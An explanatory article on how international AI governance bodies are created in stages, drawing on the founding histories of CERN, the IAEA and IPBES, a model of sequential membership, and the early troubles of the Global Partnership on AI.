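# How new international AI governance bodies are created: consultation, drafts, funding and founding

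## What does it mean to create an international AI body in stages?

An international AI body is a standing organisation, panel or forum that has members from several countries and a task concerning artificial intelligence. Examples include the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, and the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations agreed in 2025 to create. One-off summits and lists of ethical principles do not count. Since 2018 governments have tried to create several such bodies, and researchers, companies and campaign groups have proposed dozens more.

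International organisations are usually created in stages. The steps include studying the problem, consulting people about it, drafting and revising a text, securing funding, getting governments to vote or sign, sometimes obtaining parliamentary approval, and opening an office with staff. Different people control each step, and the process can stall at any of them.

### The usual steps

The first stage is normally research. It produces a report, often with options for an institution, and whoever commissions the report sets its scope. The UN General Assembly, where all member states sit, makes about 250 requests for reports from the Secretary-General in a single session, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' 2017 handbook on the Assembly. UN departments draft the reports and the Secretary-General's office clears them. A report does not commit anyone to anything. When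 the Assembly "takes note" of one, it only acknowledges receipt.

The next stage is stakeholder consultation, an organised request for views from people who are affected or have expertise but do not make the decision. It produces submissions and usually a summary. The organiser chooses whom to ask, what to ask, and how much of the responses to use.

Drafting turns all this into a mandate, the written statement of what the body may and must do. The zero draft is the first full text put forward for negotiation. When the Assembly asks its president to lead the talks, the president appoints one or more ambassadors to run them and write the drafts. Often there are two, from different states, called co-facilitators. They cannot impose a text, but writing the drafts gives them considerable influence.

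Funding has the least fixed place in the order of stages. A new body may draw on an existing organisation's budget, agreed contributions from its members, or a trust fund of voluntary donations. Funders have influence over the body even when its mandate gives them no formal role.

Adoption is the formal act that fixes the form and content of a text. Adopting a resolution can complete the legal work, but a treaty still requires a good deal more. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature subject to ratification does not yet bind the state, although the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal consent that binds it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the time between signature and ratification allows governments to seek approval at home and pass the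 necessary laws. Control therefore passes from diplomats to cabinets and parliaments, which work to their own schedules.

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require certain kinds of state to be among those that ratify, which in effect lets those states delay the founding of the body. Entry into force can take many years. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations was still not in force when the Treaty Collection issued its guide in 1999. States that did not sign a treaty can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

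Staffing, last on the list, gives the body a secretariat, the permanent staff that runs it between its members' meetings. Without a secretariat, follow-up depends on whichever government is chairing.

Few real cases keep to this order. The annex to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, set up a preparatory commission that could hire an executive secretary and staff before the first general conference met. *Constituent Instruments of the Contemporary Intergovernmental Organizations* (Gadkowski, 2025) describes a longer interim period, in which the European Space Agency worked under a provisional agreement from 1975 until its convention entered into force in 1980. So "founded" can mean different things depending on who is speaking and when.

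### Consulting, negotiating and deciding

In a consultation, people give opinions that the organiser may ignore. Negotiators represent parties that can withhold their agreement. A decision makes the text official. Outsiders confuse consultation, negotiation and decision partly because all three may take place in the same meeting room within a month.

General Assembly procedure keeps the stages fairly strictly separate. Civil society groups can take part in informal meetings, but the Assembly cannot take decisions there, and only member states or the Assembly's president can formally submit a draft. During negotiations, the facilitator circulates compilation texts, in which square brackets show which state wants which words. When a paragraph is marked "agreed ad ref", delegations have agreed to it in principle but must still give final approval. Towards the end, the draft may go into "silence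 procedure", in which the text counts as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. The Assembly then decides in a formal meeting, where it adopts the draft without a vote unless a state asks for one. Adoption without a vote is called consensus, and it is weaker than unanimity, which requires every state present to vote the same way. If there is a vote, a simple majority is enough for most subjects, but budgetary questions need two thirds.

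UN vocabulary can be confusing here because diplomats use "informal consultations" to mean talks among states. *Zero Draft Resolutions on ECOSOC HLPF Review Available* (2026), a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes an example from outside AI. The co-facilitators of a review of two UN economic and development forums began with an elements paper, a sketch of what the text might contain. They held two rounds of informal consultations with member states and then issued a nine-page zero draft. A third round followed on 1 May, with written comments from member states due on 4 May. All the participants were parties to the eventual decision, so this was not stakeholder consultation. A useful question about any "consultation" is whether the participants could have blocked the text.

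### Three routes to a new body

The quickest legal way to create a body is through a resolution of an existing organisation. The General Assembly set up the UN Industrial Development Organization this way in 1966. No parliament has to ratify anything, and the new body can use its parent's staff and procedures. If a draft resolution would cost more than the UN budget already provides, however, the UN's staff prepare a statement of the costs, and the Assembly's budget committee must consider the draft before the Assembly can adopt it. Sponsors sometimes try to avoid this by writing "within available resources" into the text, but it does not always work. A body created this way also has a weak legal basis, because Assembly resolutions do not bind states, except for decisions on payments to the UN's budgets, and a later resolution can alter what an earlier one created. The industrial organisation's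 members eventually wanted a firmer legal basis and signed a separate constitution for it in April 1979, a conversion that Gadkowski treats as exceptional.

The founding agreement is the treaty or resolution that legally creates a body. When it is a new treaty, it also serves as the body's constitution, and the body becomes a legal person on the day the treaty enters into force. The treaty can also place binding duties on the body's members. Two states are enough to create a body this way, as Argentina and Uruguay did in 1975 with a commission for the river between them. However, treaties take time, and the states that matter most may never ratify. States can make the first agreement easier to reach by starting with a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves binding detail to later protocols. They agreed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol,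 with its specific obligations, two years later.

The remaining route is to start work first and settle the legal form afterwards, if ever. Governments have done this. Six Soviet-bloc states announced a council for economic cooperation in January 1949 and ran it for ten years before signing a charter. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, held its founding conference in September 1960 and adopted its statutes about four months later, in January 1961. Private founders can also start this way. They usually register an association under one country's law, according to *How do international organizations get registered/created?* by the Union of International Associations (UIA), which keeps records of such groups. Registration gives the association legal standing in that country but does not make any government a member. States that like the result still have to adopt it through a resolution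 or a treaty.

The best-known informal start in AI is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that meeting without formal structures helped to win political commitment, and that moving too fast towards a full secretariat could be expensive and reduce flexibility. They recommend a small semi-permanent team that stays on from one host to the next and grows if its workload does. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, so its praise for the format is partly self-assessment. But the memo also acknowledges that hosts differ in resources and interests, and that without a common staff nobody reliably tracks what governments and companies promised at the previous summit.

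### Measuring how far a body has got

Governments like to announce a new body early, so it helps to be able to check how much of it exists. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) score a body's formalisation from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, decision-making rules and a clear definition of who its members are.

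They did not score the IAEA, but it makes a good example because its founding treaty is public. It would score 5 out of 5. The treaty, called the IAEA Statute, is the charter, and it provides for staff in Article VII and finance in Article XIV. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, where most questions need a simple majority and a few listed ones need two thirds. Article IV defines membership. The initial members were eligible states that signed within ninety days and deposited a ratification, and later applicants need the General Conference's approval.

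Guey and colleagues scored fifteen cases in June 2026. They gave the Global Partnership on AI a 4, the UN's scientific panel and its companion dialogue a combined 3, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's project, a 1. The last score is for the proposal. According to the Hungarian publication Ludovika, the founding document was not yet public in July 2026, so outsiders could not check the structure or budget.

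A body gets the same point for a token budget as for a large one, and no point depends on whether the important states have joined or whether the body has done anything. The European Union's AI Act scores a full 5 although it is a law, not an organisation. The researchers based the scores on their reading of public documents and did not formally test whether other coders would agree. It seems safer to use the score to follow one body over time than to rank bodies.

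### What the bodies are for, and the thinner literature on founding them

Most writing on international AI bodies concerns their functions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. Some bodies would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and others political consensus and norms, as the G20 does. A third kind would coordinate national policy and regulation, like the International Civil Aviation Organization. A fourth, especially popular model is a body that enforces standards or restrictions, usually patterned on the IAEA. Fewer authors proposed bodies for stabilisation and emergency response, like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for weaknesses. The last two models are joint research, as at the physics laboratory CERN, and the distribution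 of benefits or access, as in the vaccine alliance Gavi.

What a body does limits how it can be created. A scientific panel can be set up by resolution, because it only has to publish. An inspectorate that enters data centres needs states to accept binding duties, so it would probably need a treaty. Any new body also has to fit into what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies in one field, none of which ranks above the others. Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred institutions dealing with AI.

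The 2023 literature offered much less on how to create a body. Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals were vague about the specific attributes an institution would need. The proposals left open whether to begin formally or as an informal club, whether to decide by consensus or majority vote, and where to negotiate. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a set of conference slides by Maas (2024), outlines a desirable process: a special UN conference with a specific mandate, a few champion states hosting the rounds, two to five years of negotiation, then signature by all the major AI states and ratification, which Maas assumes would be quick.

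The gap has narrowed since 2023. There are now several staged plans, but still little comparison of how actual AI bodies were founded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out five phases towards an international agency, starting from the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (some have since changed their names). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a staged path that begins with the United States and China, offered as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. Both plans are for bodies that do not exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) focuses on what an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, should aim at and when its limits should end. It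 describes current efforts to reach such an agreement as still at a very early stage. Guey and colleagues study existing bodies, but they record the features of each body and not how it was created.

The main attempts, by date:

- 2018–2020: the Global Partnership on AI, from a French and Canadian idea to its launch.
- 2023–2026: the United Nations' scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.
- 2023–2026: agreements and institutions that researchers and campaign groups proposed or tried to start themselves.
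- 2025–2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its seat in Shanghai.
- 2026: the calls for a body to oversee frontier AI.

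## What do earlier international bodies show about the order of steps?

International AI bodies are too young to show how a founding turns out, but older bodies have complete histories. Planners for AI already borrow from two of them, the IAEA and CERN (the European physics laboratory in Geneva). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, where these two are the usual models. The biodiversity panel IPBES is a useful third case because its founders consulted for years before they decided anything.

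### CERN: a small body to plan a large one

The idea for CERN became public on 9 December 1949, when the head of France's atomic energy commission read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference on European culture in Lausanne. CERN's timeline lists the message as the first official proposal. De Broglie wanted a laboratory with more money than any single country could find. Kowarski (1961) points out in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that de Broglie did not mention nuclear physics. Kowarski, a physicist, directed one of the groups that planned the laboratory and writes as a proud insider.

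In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi put a resolution to the general conference of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. It authorised the agency to help set up regional laboratories, but named no field of research and provided little or no money. A meeting in Geneva that December settled on a large particle accelerator. Italy, France and Belgium then pledged about $10,000 between them.

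For the consultation that followed, Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, took the unusual step of choosing the experts himself instead of asking governments to appoint them. He picked physicists from eight countries, who served in their personal capacity and reported to him. They first met in May 1951. They wanted one accelerator as powerful as any in the world, and a smaller one that Europe could build quickly. They also proposed a provisional organisation to do the planning, on a budget of $200,000 to $250,000 for 12 to 18 months. They hoped, in Kowarski's words, for "an imperceptible transition to greater commitments". UNESCO called the governments together only in December 1951, with the agenda already worked out.

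Eleven governments signed the resulting agreement, which opened for signature on 15 February 1952. It took effect once five states had bound themselves to it and pledges had reached $100,000. This took less than three months, which Kowarski attributes to how little money was at stake. The new provisional council had eighteen months to design the laboratory and draft a convention for a permanent organisation. Governments thus funded a small body mainly to write the mandate of a larger one. Britain remained an observer, although it gave money and took part in the work.

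CERN's provisional council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952, before a convention existed. It discussed the draft over the winter, and the text opened for signature on 1 July 1953. Twelve states had signed by the end of the year. The convention set both the permanent mandate and the rule for sharing costs. It specified two accelerators and their approximate energies, and an annex listed the percentage of the budget that each state would pay.

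The conditions for CERN's convention to take effect gave the largest contributors control over the date. Seven states had to ratify, including Switzerland, and their shares had to total at least 75 per cent of the budget. Belgium became the seventh on 19 July 1954, but the seven accounted for only about 45 per cent. France and West Germany both deposited their ratifications on 29 September, which raised the total to 86 per cent and brought CERN into legal existence that day. If France had refused, every other signatory except Greece would have had to ratify for the convention to take effect. Britain, a former observer, had as large a share as France and had ratified first.

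Accounts written for AI policymakers tend to simplify the order of steps. A chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies, says that CERN waited for all twelve ratifications. But the deposit dates that Kowarski printed show that only nine had been deposited by the founding day. Italy, one of the first three countries to pledge money, did not ratify until February 1955.

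In the fifteen months between signature and entry into force, the council acted as if ratification were certain. It hired staff, moved the team designing the larger machine to Geneva and started major excavation work on 17 May 1954. By the end of September it had 120 staff. Kowarski admits that all this would have been wasted if ratification had failed. But spending from May 1952 to September 1954 was modest, at about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3 per cent of the 130 million that the planners expected the first seven years to cost.

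Kowarski credits the head start to an ambitious, clearly defined goal, to scientists' involvement at every stage, and to the decision to run a cheap first stage while lawyers and parliaments did their work. Kowarski could find no earlier scientific organisation that had done the same. The explanation is plausible, but it is based only on a successful case.

### The IAEA: a grand plan fails, a modest one is redrafted

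The first attempt to create an international body for nuclear control failed, and a later one succeeded. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an atomic energy commission in its first resolution. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented what became known as the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would control the world's uranium and thorium. It could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked.

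Within a week the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning nuclear weapons and would have to destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. They would discuss controls only after that. Neither side would make the first concession, and the commission gave up in 1949 after some 200 sessions.

A different order of steps might not have saved the plan, even though the open dispute was about order. Fischer, in a history of the IAEA published by the agency, notes that Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb programme and that few rulers anywhere would have handed so much power to an international body. Hatz reviews research that offers further reasons. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the plan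 as a way to make American dominance permanent. It did not help that the US Congress passed a law during the talks that forbade sharing even civilian nuclear information with other countries.

The UN commission failed, but Kowarski recalls that the physicists whom governments had summoned as experts learned there to work with diplomats. Some of the private talks that led to CERN began among them.

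On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the General Assembly, in which the nuclear powers would contribute some of their material to a common pool and a new agency would make it available for peaceful uses. The United States tried for much of 1954 to get Moscow's agreement, failed, and announced that it would go ahead anyway. That December the Assembly unanimously endorsed the agency. The same month Britain wrote a first draft of the statute, which the Americans revised.

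In 1955, eight governments negotiated the draft statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Washington, five of which were included because they produced uranium. They planned to agree on the statute and found the agency before inviting other countries to join. But in July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and promised 50 kilograms of uranium-235, and in August the United States sent the draft to all members of the UN and its specialised agencies for comment.

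Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, writes that other governments had complained in the General Assembly of having too little chance to exchange views. To "offset criticism", the sponsors then promised a conference on the final text. They also added the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to the drafting group. The enlarged group of twelve met eighteen times between February and April 1956 and received written comments from six more governments.

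Widening the group changed the text less than one might expect. The planned board grew from 16 seats to 23, and India devised the regional formula for filling them. India also won a phrase that limited inspections to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". But India and the two Soviet-bloc states lost by nine votes to three on most of the divisive points, and the rules on inspection became more detailed than in the eight-nation draft. In his report, a confidential letter to the US Secretary of State, Wadsworth explained frankly that the result was acceptable because Washington could count on at least 13 of the 23 board members.

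The group decided to invite 87 nations to the final conference, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from June 1956. Eighty-two attended when it opened in New York on 20 September. The rules favoured the existing draft. An amendment needed two thirds of the participating states, and delegations had to submit proposals by the end of the eighth working day. On 23 October the conference approved a text very close to the one from Washington. (The Microsoft collection says that the UN General Assembly adopted it. The UN supplied the building and the services, but this was a separate conference.)

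Thailand proposed a late amendment that let the agency inspect any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates found this naive, since they thought no government would volunteer for inspection. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fischer thinks the United States prompted Thailand to propose it, so the amendment may not show the benefit of consulting outsiders.

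Eighty-one states signed the statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957 with 26 ratifications. In the meantime, a preparatory commission of 18 states had worked on the first programme and budget.

The United States announced its large contribution of nuclear material only after the mandate was agreed. India had openly challenged the Americans to say how much they would give. They refused, and Wadsworth advised the Secretary of State to keep withholding the figure to preserve bargaining power. At the end of the conference, the United States announced 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and said it would match whatever others gave before July 1960. The pool remained small. Many in Congress preferred to supply countries directly, which let them decide who received the material.

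### IPBES: seven years from consultation to founding

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on nature for governments. Its founders set it up slowly. The best record of its early years is in *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations.

In January 2005 a conference in Paris produced a proposal, backed by the French government, to consult on whether biodiversity needed a standing international source of scientific expertise. A steering committee first met in February 2006. Its secretariat turned a set of case studies into a paper on "needs and options", which the organisers took to regional meetings in Montreal, Yaoundé, Geneva, Beijing, Bariloche and Alotau. Participants in Beijing wanted an independent panel of governments, those in Geneva favoured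 a "network of networks", and those in Alotau preferred a body driven by civil society. In November 2007 the committee ended its work without recommending a new institution. It invited the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), among others, to convene a meeting on the question.

Almost three years of stakeholder consultation produced no decision, and governments took over. France and experts acting in a personal capacity wrote a concept note and sent it out for peer review. UNEP then held three meetings open to governments and other groups, in Malaysia in November 2008, Nairobi in October 2009 and Busan, South Korea, in June 2010. Between the first two meetings, it studied the gaps left by existing scientific bodies.

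When delegates from 85 countries met in Busan, the United States, China and Colombia would not say whether the panel should exist until they knew what it would do, so delegates had to negotiate its functions first. The panel would answer requests from governments, assess existing knowledge, identify useful policy tools and help poorer countries build expertise. Brazil refused to accept any text on founding the panel unless it mentioned consensus, and delegates settled on a plenary that "should in general take decisions by consensus". The other countries adopted the text calling for the panel over objections from Cuba and Nicaragua.

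The meeting also agreed to raise money through a trust fund of voluntary donations, though it did not agree how much to raise. Brazil, India and South Africa had preferred fixed contributions because these are more predictable, but the EU, the United States and Mexico said they could not accept this.

In December 2010 the General Assembly took note of the Busan outcome and asked UNEP to call a plenary meeting. According to IPBES's own legal history, the UN's lawyers concluded that taking note had not created a UN body. Governments therefore had to found the platform themselves. After one more session, in Nairobi, they met in Panama City and adopted a founding resolution on 21 April 2012. Koetz (2012) counts 94 founding governments in *From establishment to operationalisation*, a set of slides from the European Commission's environment department, while IISD recorded 103 countries at the meeting.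 The resolution is not legally binding, and Koetz described its content as the "bare minimum" needed to establish the platform.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the budget and several legal questions were still open when delegates left Panama. Its *Summary report, 21–26 January 2013* (2013) covers the first session of the new plenary, by which time the panel had 105 members. Germany, the host of the secretariat, promised €1 million a year. The members adopted an initial budget, elected a chair and asked UNEP to supply the staff, but they still could not agree on how to admit observers or whether the EU could join as a member in its own right.

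### Three orders side by side

| | CERN | IAEA | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public proposal | December 1949 | December 1953 | January 2005 |
| Main consultation | 1951, chosen physicists | 1955–56, governments' comments on a draft | 2006–07, regional meetings |
| Mandate | July 1953 | October 1956 | Functions June 2010, resolution April 2012 |
| Money | Planning funds from December 1950; cost shares fixed with the mandate | Main pledge after the text; first budget in 1957 | Type of fund June 2010; first budget January 2013 |
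| Legal founding | September 1954 | July 1957 | April 2012 |
| Proposal to founding | 4 years 9 months | 3 years 7 months | 7 years 3 months |

How long each body took to create depends on the starting point chosen. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) includes the failed talks of 1946 to 1948 in the agency's history. Counting from the Baruch Plan, the IAEA took eleven years to create, the longest of the three.

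In every case, a study or proposal came before any funding. The order of the later steps varied, as did the role of consultation. CERN's founders collected a little money early and used it to write the mandate. The IAEA's main sponsor withheld its contribution until it had seen the mandate. The governments behind IPBES settled the mandate and founded the body before they had a budget. At CERN, consultation produced the plan. At the IAEA, it tested a plan that a few governments already had, and for IPBES it mostly revealed disagreement.

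### Start with a few committed states?

The eight nations that drafted the IAEA statute meant to found the agency first and invite other states later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) gives a formal argument for this order. In its model, an organisation that begins with the states that want the most cooperation, and admits others as their preferences come closer, tends to reach deeper cooperation than one that admits everybody at the start. Cooperation is deeper when states depart further from what they would have done anyway. If reluctant states are present at the founding, they pull the first agreement down towards their own level, and later agreements start from there.

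A simplified example shows the mechanism, though it leaves out most of the published model. Suppose five states prefer cooperation at levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where a higher number means stricter duties. Members decide by majority, so the level settles at the median member's preference.

If all five states found the body together, their median is 6, so the level is set at 6. If only the states at 6, 8 and 10 found it, the level is 8. The state at 4 then applies to join. It would prefer a lower level but values membership enough to accept 8. Only two of the four members now want a level below 8, which is not a majority, so the level stays at 8. The state at 2 finds 8 too demanding and stays out. The body ends up with four members at level 8, rather than the five at level 6 it would have had if all five had founded it.

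Suppose the last state joins after all, perhaps because the others offer it money. The states at 2, 4 and 6 are a majority of the five, and all three prefer 6 to 8, so they vote the level down to 6. That is the level it would have had if everyone had joined on the first day. Under a pure median rule, then, the order of entry makes no lasting difference once every state has joined.

Starting small keeps its advantage only if something stops newcomers from renegotiating the original agreement. In this example, a two-thirds rule would stop them, because lowering the level would take four of the five votes and only three states want to lower it. Founders of real bodies do include such safeguards. CERN's convention, for example, required a unanimous decision to admit new states and written acceptance from every member for an amendment.

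The example rests on several other assumptions:

- Cooperation varies along a single scale, and each state has one preferred point on it.
- States vote for what they prefer, and membership does not change their preferences.
- Staying out costs something, so that a reluctant state will accept more than it wanted in order to get in.
- The founders can refuse an applicant, and the existing level continues when a vote is tied.
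- All states matter equally to the problem.

The last of these is the weakest. Multiplying members by level gives the small start a score of 32, only slightly higher than the inclusive one's 30. The deeper agreement could also be less useful if the absent state has the most dangerous programme. An atomic authority without the Soviet Union would have been easy to found in 1946, but it would not have served most of its purpose.

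### The case for including everyone

The argument for including many states from the start begins with the possibility that their preferences will change, whereas in the model they are fixed. States that take part in meetings, share data and hear the same scientific reports may come to want more cooperation. A state that helps to write the rules also has less reason to see them as a rival's project. And when harm crosses borders, the activity that causes it can move to a country that stayed out and still affect the members.

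It is hard to establish whether membership changes what states want. Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) examined this claim for environmental agreements in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* and found little support for it. Downs and Barsoom were testing the main rival to the sequential argument, which they had made with a third researcher, so a sceptical reader may want to see others repeat the test.

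The founders of IPBES accepted a slow process, a resolution without legal force and voluntary funding in exchange for broad membership. The panel had 105 members within nine months of its founding, including many that had doubted whether it should exist. This trade-off was probably reasonable for a panel that publishes assessments, because a country that dislikes a report can ignore it, but it would be much worse for an inspectorate.

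The IAEA does not fit either side neatly. Under the model, admitting India and the Soviet bloc should have weakened the statute. They did try to weaken it, but the original sponsors still had the votes, and the wider group produced a more detailed inspection system than the narrow one had. It probably helped that joining required little of states. Fischer and Wadsworth both point out that the only firm obligation was to pay a share of the administrative costs. A state accepted inspections only if it took the agency's help or asked to be inspected.

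### Framework conventions: everyone first, the hard duties later

A framework convention with later protocols is meant to combine the two approaches. The first treaty requires little, so almost any state can join. It typically creates a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, commits members to research and reporting, and sets out how to adopt protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Membership is therefore broad from the start, and states willing to go further take on stronger obligations in stages.

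The method worked well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not require any country to cut production of any chemical. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and by September 1987 governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol, with its timetable of cuts. They have tightened it several times since. The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which put those countries at a disadvantage. The sequential argument depends partly on the assumption that staying out carries such a disadvantage.

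The same method has worked less well for climate change. Governments adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto entered into force only in 2005, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The convention gave negotiators a permanent place to meet and an agreed way to write further agreements, but it could not make governments want them. A framework can also reduce the pressure for hard commitments, since ministers can point to a treaty they have already signed.

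### International staff as designers

The staff of existing organisations often do much of the designing, although both theories treat states as the designers. *Organizational Progeny* (Johnson 2014) assembled data on nearly 200 intergovernmental organisations and found that when international staff helped design a new body, states' means of controlling it, such as vetoes, power over funding and close oversight, tended to be weaker. Staff have expertise and time, and they can draft options before governments have formed a view. They also have a motive, since they would rather work with new bodies that member states cannot easily control.

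UNESCO had extensive influence of this kind over the founding of CERN. Auger, a UNESCO official, chose the consultants, who suggested the provisional organisation's senior officers. Six of the seven people who ended up in those posts had been on Auger's board. His office also wrote the organisation's first regulations. UNEP played a similar role in the founding of IPBES. It convened the meetings, prepared the papers that set out the options and later supplied the secretariat.

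Governments kept the drafting of the IAEA statute to themselves. The UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, wanted the agency closely tied to the UN, but the Western drafters wanted more distance and largely got it. They gave most of the power to a board of states and made the agency's head answer to it. This fits Johnson's finding. CERN fits it less well, because its council of government delegates kept firm control over budget and staff despite all of Auger's work.

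The pattern in Johnson's data also has more than one possible explanation. Staff may weaken state control, or governments may leave the design to staff in fields where they cared little about control to begin with. No foreign ministry, for example, would have left the design of a nuclear agency to staff.

### What three successes can prove

The main difficulty in learning from these three bodies is that all of them were successfully founded. Even if every successful founding began with expert study, that would be weak evidence that the study helped if every failed attempt began the same way. Finding out whether a particular order helps requires comparing bodies that governments founded with bodies that they only proposed.

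The International Trade Organization was never founded, although its preparation followed much the same sequence as the IAEA's. The United States published proposals in 1945, a preparatory committee produced successive drafts, and a large UN conference in Havana completed the charter in March 1948. More than fifty countries signed it, but the US Congress never approved it, and by the end of 1950 President Truman's administration had stopped seeking approval. Countries instead relied on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a provisional arrangement that 23 countries had concluded in 1947, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

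The European Defence Community is an even closer comparison with CERN. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed a treaty for a common army in May 1952, three months after the agreement that set up the provisional CERN. All but Luxembourg signed both. The French parliament rejected the defence treaty on 30 August 1954, and thirty days later France deposited its ratification of the CERN convention. Since the two projects took similar legal steps in the same decade and involved many of the same governments, the difference in outcome surely owes more to what they required of France than to the order of the steps.

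The time it takes to set up a body varies just as much. Governments set up the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force in well under a year each, without the long preparation described here.

Three cases are still enough to refute claims that something is always necessary. IPBES had a mandate before it had a budget. CERN began without Britain, an important state that only observed the provisional organisation and then became the first to ratify the permanent one. Neither CERN nor the IAEA held a public consultation.

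The bodies that were successfully founded also tended to ask little of governments at first. The provisional CERN asked them for a few tens of thousands of dollars each, the IAEA's members took on a small annual bill, and the founders of IPBES accepted no legal duties at all. Baruch, by contrast, asked for ownership of an industry and an end to the veto in a single document. Small early commitments probably help a body get founded, whatever order they come in. But the Havana charter also followed years of preparation that asked little of governments, and they still faced a large commitment at the end. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant thing about the IAEA talks was that they succeeded at all, which suggests that failure seemed normal at the time. Even Johnson's large dataset can't show how common failure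 was, because it contains only organisations that were founded.

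## When should the mission and the money be settled?

The founders of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) were less cautious than those of IPBES. They launched the partnership in June 2020 without agreeing whether its experts would advise on policy or how members would pay for the work. Two of the fifteen founders controlled most of that work. Four years after the launch, GPAI merged with the AI programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies that studies policy and writes voluntary standards.

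The obvious lesson is to settle the mission and the money before the launch. Two months after the merger, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed nearly the opposite in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. Donors would fund an institution at once so that it could start work, and governments could decide later whether to adopt it.

### From a panel to a partnership

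Canada and France originally wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the fullest account of what became of the plan. Canada proposed an International Panel on AI during its presidency of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. France then took the idea to the leaders' summit in Biarritz, where every member except the United States supported it.

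Italy chaired the G7 in 2017, Canada in 2018 and France in 2019, when the leaders met in Biarritz in August. Brookings dates the Canadian and French presidencies a year too early. The plan was therefore about two years old when the partnership started work.

Relations between Washington and the two sponsors were strained, and Canada and France saw the panel partly as a check on the American preference for light regulation. The United States changed its position in 2020 because, according to Brookings, it wanted to influence the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The panel had to change its name when the United States joined, because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. Washington also backed the OECD as host of the secretariat and suggested the OECD's AI Principles, a set of voluntary standards from 2019, as the common foundation.

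A panel modelled on the climate panel would have had the recognisable job of assessing research and publishing the results. A "partnership" was easier to join because the word could mean almost anything.

Fourteen countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, founded GPAI with the European Union on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). By 2024 it had 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and Brookings considers this growth its most demonstrable success. GPAI's expansion resembled the approach Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend, which is to begin with willing members and admit others later. But their argument concerns deep cooperation, and GPAI required so little of its members that newcomers could hardly dilute its commitments.

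### What the founders left open

Brookings blames the partnership's troubles on its structure, its budget and its mission. All three problems stem from questions the members had not settled together at the launch.

One question was who directed the experts. Canada and France had pictured an independent institution under their leadership and valued the OECD mainly for its legal and administrative convenience. So the secretariat sat at the OECD, but centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The centres also convened the larger expert group that was meant to resemble the IPCC. Other governments had no clear way to contribute and concluded that the partnership belonged to its two founders.

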